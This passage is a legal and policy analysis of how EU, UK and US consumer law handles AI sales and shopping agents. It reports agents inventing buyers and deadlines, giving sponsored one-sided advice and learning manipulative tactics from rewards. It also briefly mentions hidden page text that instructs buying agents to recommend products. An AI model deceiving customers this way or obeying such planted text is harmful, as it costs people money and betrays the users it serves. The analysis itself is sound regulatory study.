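The proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend the definition of vulnerability to people whose judgment is impaired by a serious misfortune or circumstance. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal is more critical and suggests that being vulnerable would no longer be enough. The wording would probably cover a recent bereavement, but perhaps not ordinary loneliness or a bad week.

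American law offers the student even less protection. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, emotional harm alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The wasted $150 is a financial injury, but the shop could argue that she was free to say no. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from users' engagement, but this was only a request for information and did not concern shopping chatbots.

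Hidden promotion is easier to prohibit, at least when an outside company pays for it. EU law requires businesses to make their commercial intent clear, and the blacklist bans search results that don't disclose paid placement. Busch thinks existing rules on explaining how a site ranks products probably cover an agent's recommendations too. In the United States, a 2015 FTC policy statement treats advertising as deceptive if it misleads people into thinking it is independent or impartial.

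These rules fit paid placement better than one-sided advice. A shop assistant who pushes the shop's most profitable laptop breaks no general duty, since customers expect shops to favor their own interests. A dull but accurate description of a rival product does not look like a hidden advertisement either, although such descriptions were associated with readers choosing sponsored books.

A shop can obey the laws that require chatbots to identify themselves and still hide the fact that a laptop manufacturer pays for every recommendation. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty now applies, though the EU has revised some of the act's deadlines, as Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) describes. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead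 people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. A broader Maine law, passed in 2025, requires a business to disclose its chatbot if a reasonable customer might take it for a person.

### Many small losses

Article 5 of the AI Act seems at first to fit manipulative sales agents better. It prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

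Both prohibitions apply only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A false claim that costs the student $35 falls far short of that threshold. If the same claim cost 100,000 customers $35 each, the total would be $3.5 million, but no single customer would have suffered significant harm.

A regulator could argue that harm to the customers should be counted together, because Article 5 refers to harm to a group of persons as well as to individuals. The Commission's 2025 guidelines give this argument some support, since they include financial harm and list its scale and cumulative effects among the relevant factors. But the act's preamble says that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Busch calls the prohibition vague and says its application to agents that buy and sell is untested.

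Akbulut and colleagues measured effects below the legal threshold, partly because causing participants significant harm would be unethical and partly because small individual harms can add up to a large one for society. Such research can therefore reveal a problem that Article 5 doesn't cover.

Another gap concerns loneliness, which the guidelines exclude from the prohibition on exploiting vulnerabilities because anyone can be lonely, whatever their social or economic situation. Under the guidelines, exploiting loneliness might still count as a manipulative technique, but the harm must be significant. An agent that persuaded an isolated widower to spend his savings on worthless investments could meet that test, but one that sold him an unnecessary warranty every few months probably would not, unless a court considered the purchases together.

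Ordinary consumer law is better suited to small losses. The EU directive sets no minimum loss, and under the FTC's policy statement, a small harm to many people can be a substantial injury. In June 2023, the FTC sued Amazon, accusing it of enrolling people in its Prime subscription without their clear consent and making it hard to cancel. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to a settlement that included $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers, or about $43 each, an amount few of them would have sued over.

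### Proving what an agent wrote

Website designs are fairly easy to investigate because every visitor sees much the same page. A language model may give one customer a made-up deadline and the next an accurate answer, which makes its sales tactics harder to investigate.

Under EU law, courts and regulators can require a business to prove its factual claims, and can treat a claim as false if the business doesn't prove it. If the student saves her chat, the shop may have to show that the buyer at six o'clock existed. In a 2015 case about the cable company UPC, the Court of Justice also held that wrong information given to a single customer can be a misleading practice, even if the mistake was unintentional.

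Regulators could pose as customers, but rare tactics are hard to catch this way. If an agent makes a false scarcity claim in one conversation out of 200, 100 test conversations have a 39% chance of producing one. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 600. Shops might also find ways to recognize the testers.

One-sided advice is even harder to prove. Salvi and colleagues could detect it because they had written the agents' instructions and knew which books were sponsored. They warn that auditing a commercial system is difficult without access to its objectives and logs.

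A customer who didn't save her chat can ask the shop for it under European data-protection law, but the shop may already have deleted it. The AI Act's record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems, which don't generally include shop chatbots. Even a full transcript may not explain an agent's decision. *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper from a group of British regulators called the DRCF, gives the example of a customer who can't effectively challenge a refused refund because nobody can tell her why the agent refused it.

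### Tactics nobody asked for

The shop's manager may not have known that the agent invented a buyer, but this makes little difference to the shop's responsibility to the customer. A business is responsible if an agent it uses does something illegal, according to the CMA's March 2026 guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that this applies even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows how the CMA is likely to use its powers. In the United States, the FTC doesn't have to prove that a company intended to deceive anyone.

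After Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong advice about bereavement fares, the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. A California law that took effect in January 2026 similarly bars companies that develop or use an AI from defending themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

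The AI Act refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, but under the Commission's guidelines an AI system can meet this description without any person intending it to, for example because it learned manipulation from its training data or because manipulation earned it higher ratings. A shop that trained its agent on sales figures could therefore be liable for tactics that the training happened to reward.

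It is less clear how the shop and its suppliers should divide the cost. The shop chose the sales target, but another company may have built the agent and a third may have trained the underlying model. The shop can try to recover its losses under its contracts, though a small shop has probably accepted the supplier's standard terms. The EU's new product liability rules include software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so the student couldn't use them to recover her $35.

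American regulators have recently been cautious about acting against suppliers of AI tools. In 2024, the FTC took action against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce detailed fake reviews. The agency set aside the resulting order in December 2025, after the government had told it to review past decisions that might burden AI development.

### Buyers represented by agents

Consumer law assumes that a person reads the offer and clicks a button. Busch points out that agents increasingly exchange data directly, without a web page, which makes some rules impossible to follow. EU law, for example, requires a customer to acknowledge explicitly that an order obliges her to pay. It is unclear whether her agent can do this for her.

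If the shop lies to the student's agent about another buyer, existing law probably still protects her, since the same lie would mislead a person and the agent is spending her money. Tricks that affect only software are harder cases. A product page could contain hidden text instructing agents to recommend the product, or an image altered in ways that people can't see. Neither would deceive the average consumer. A court might still find a breach of professional diligence, but no blacklist item was written with such tricks in mind.

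Busch thinks agents may be less susceptible than people to countdown timers and shaming messages, but stresses that this is unproven. In *DECEPTICON*, urgency and scarcity succeeded far more often against agents than against people, which suggests that it would be unwise to rely on agents being less susceptible.

The Digital Fairness Act would regulate companies that offer buying agents to consumers, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by lawyers at William Fry. When the student first uses an agent, she would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only some, such as those above a certain price, or none. If the provider was paid to propose a particular laptop, or had any other conflict of interest with the shop, the agent would have to disclose this and get her confirmation whatever setting she had chosen. An agent funded by subscriptions,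 with no such conflict, could buy without asking her if she had chosen to confirm none.

These rules wouldn't cover financial services. They also don't seem to cover a chatbot that only sells on the shop's behalf, because they concern software that makes contracts for the consumer. The general ban on manipulative interfaces would apply to the shop, but it may not protect an agent that never uses the interface.

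It is not yet clear who is liable for an agent's own mistakes. If the student's agent exceeds her limit or obeys a hidden instruction, EU consumer law gives little guidance on whether she, the agent's provider or the shop should bear the loss. American courts have started with a different question, in a case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. In 2026 a federal appeals court held, on the evidence before it, that the user who directs a shopping agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems for the purposes of a computer-fraud law. The decision may help shoppers use the agents they prefer, but it doesn't settle who pays when those agents make a bad purchase.

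No law entitles a customer to an agent as good as the shop's.

### Remedies and their drawbacks

Disclosure is the least burdensome remedy, but "Sponsored" labels barely reduced chatbots' persuasiveness in the book experiment. Requiring confirmation, as the Digital Fairness Act would for conflicts of interest, at least interrupts the purchase, though people may approve these requests without reading them. Domínguez de Olazábal raises a similar concern about the proposal's off switches for addictive features, comparing them to cookie banners, which companies made so annoying that people blamed the privacy rules.

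A shop could instead separate advice from selling. One chatbot would answer questions without any sales target, and another, clearly identified as a seller, would make offers. The student, when she was upset, could then have asked the adviser whether she needed the data-protection plan. But somebody has to pay for the adviser. Britain largely banned commissions on retail investment advice from the end of 2012, which removed a conflict of interest, but many people with modest savings found advice too expensive or hard to get. Shops might likewise offer no advice if it couldn't lead to a sale. Advice is also hard to separate fully from selling, since an adviser can favor a product by choosing which true facts to mention.

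Audits could uncover biases that customers can't see. An auditor would need the prompts, the transcripts and the shop's records of stock and prices. Prompts alone aren't enough, because an agent can learn a tactic from its reward, as one creditor in *EmoDebt* learned to act sad. The main objection is privacy, because transcripts contain people's debts, illnesses and family troubles, and keeping them for auditors creates a store of the information that a manipulative seller would want. Independent auditors could work with random samples after the shop removes names, though a detailed story can still identify someone.

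Direct limits on tactics don't require customers to notice anything. The Digital Fairness Act's new blacklist of ten manipulative designs includes fake notifications and repeated attempts to reverse a customer's decision. Banning such attempts could stop an agent from pitching again after a clear refusal. DSA Observatory (2026) proposes a broader standard, under which exploiting a person's digital vulnerability would be a breach of professional diligence. Specific bans are easier to enforce than broad standards, but an agent trained to sell may switch to a tactic that isn't on the list. The proposed Act lets the Commission add new designs without a new law. Sibony and colleagues support this power and want it to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices.

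An agent loyal to the buyer could spot false claims and ignore flattery on her behalf. Busch suggests a duty of "loyalty by design", with disclosure of any commercial relationship that could influence the agent. But a loyal agent can still bargain badly. The weak buyer agents in Zhu and colleagues' simulations had no conflict of interest and still paid too much. If loyal agents depend on subscriptions, the customers with the least money may end up with free agents that have to earn commissions. Public funding or a minimum standard of competence could reduce the gap between these customers and paying subscribers, but regulators would need a reliable test of bargaining ability, and the rankings of models in simulations are not yet stable enough to provide one.

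Some protections could also be built into the technical standards that agents use to trade. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), a summary of Busch's paper by the think tank that published it, calls this "compliance by protocol". A shop might have to send its current stock and its lowest price in the past 30 days as data with every offer. The shop could still send false figures, but they would be in a fixed place where the buyer's agent could record them. A regulator could then compare them with the shop's accounts, though no similar check would work for appeals to sympathy.

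### Whether existing law is enough

There is a reasonable case against writing new rules for selling agents. The existing bans cover false deadlines whether a person, a website or a language model writes them. CXM's *UK Regulator Reminds Businesses* reports that the CMA considers effects on consumers' decisions more important than the novelty of the technology. EU consumer law has also changed a good deal in recent years. *Digital Fairness Act*, by the Irish law firm A&L Goodbody, describes the updated rules as still settling in and notes growing numbers of cross-border investigations and class actions. Regulators might learn more by enforcing these rules for a few years than by replacing them.

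New rules could also make useful agents less common. A chatbot can answer a question at midnight in the customer's own language, and shoppers on the platform Fang and colleagues studied bought more with no sign of more returns. Salvi and colleagues note that conversational agents could help people work out what they want, flag misleading claims and find products that serve their needs more than the shop's profit margin. A shop can also correct all its agents at once, which is much harder with 500 salespeople on commission. If the rules make sales agents too risky to use, many customers will have to rely on a search box and wait in a phone queue instead.

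Domínguez de Olazábal replies that existing law often did prohibit deceptive designs, but they spread because regulators had to prove each one unfair through a complicated legal assessment. Busch notes that the EU regulated online platforms only after a few companies dominated them, when change had become difficult and costly. He thinks waiting is now riskier than acting too early.

The argument for relying on existing law is strongest for false scarcity and invented prices, where the main problem is a lack of evidence. In those cases, a duty to keep transcripts for a limited time would help more than another ban. The argument is weaker for tricks aimed at a buyer's software and for advice shaped by a hidden sponsor, because better evidence doesn't help if it is unclear which rule the seller broke.
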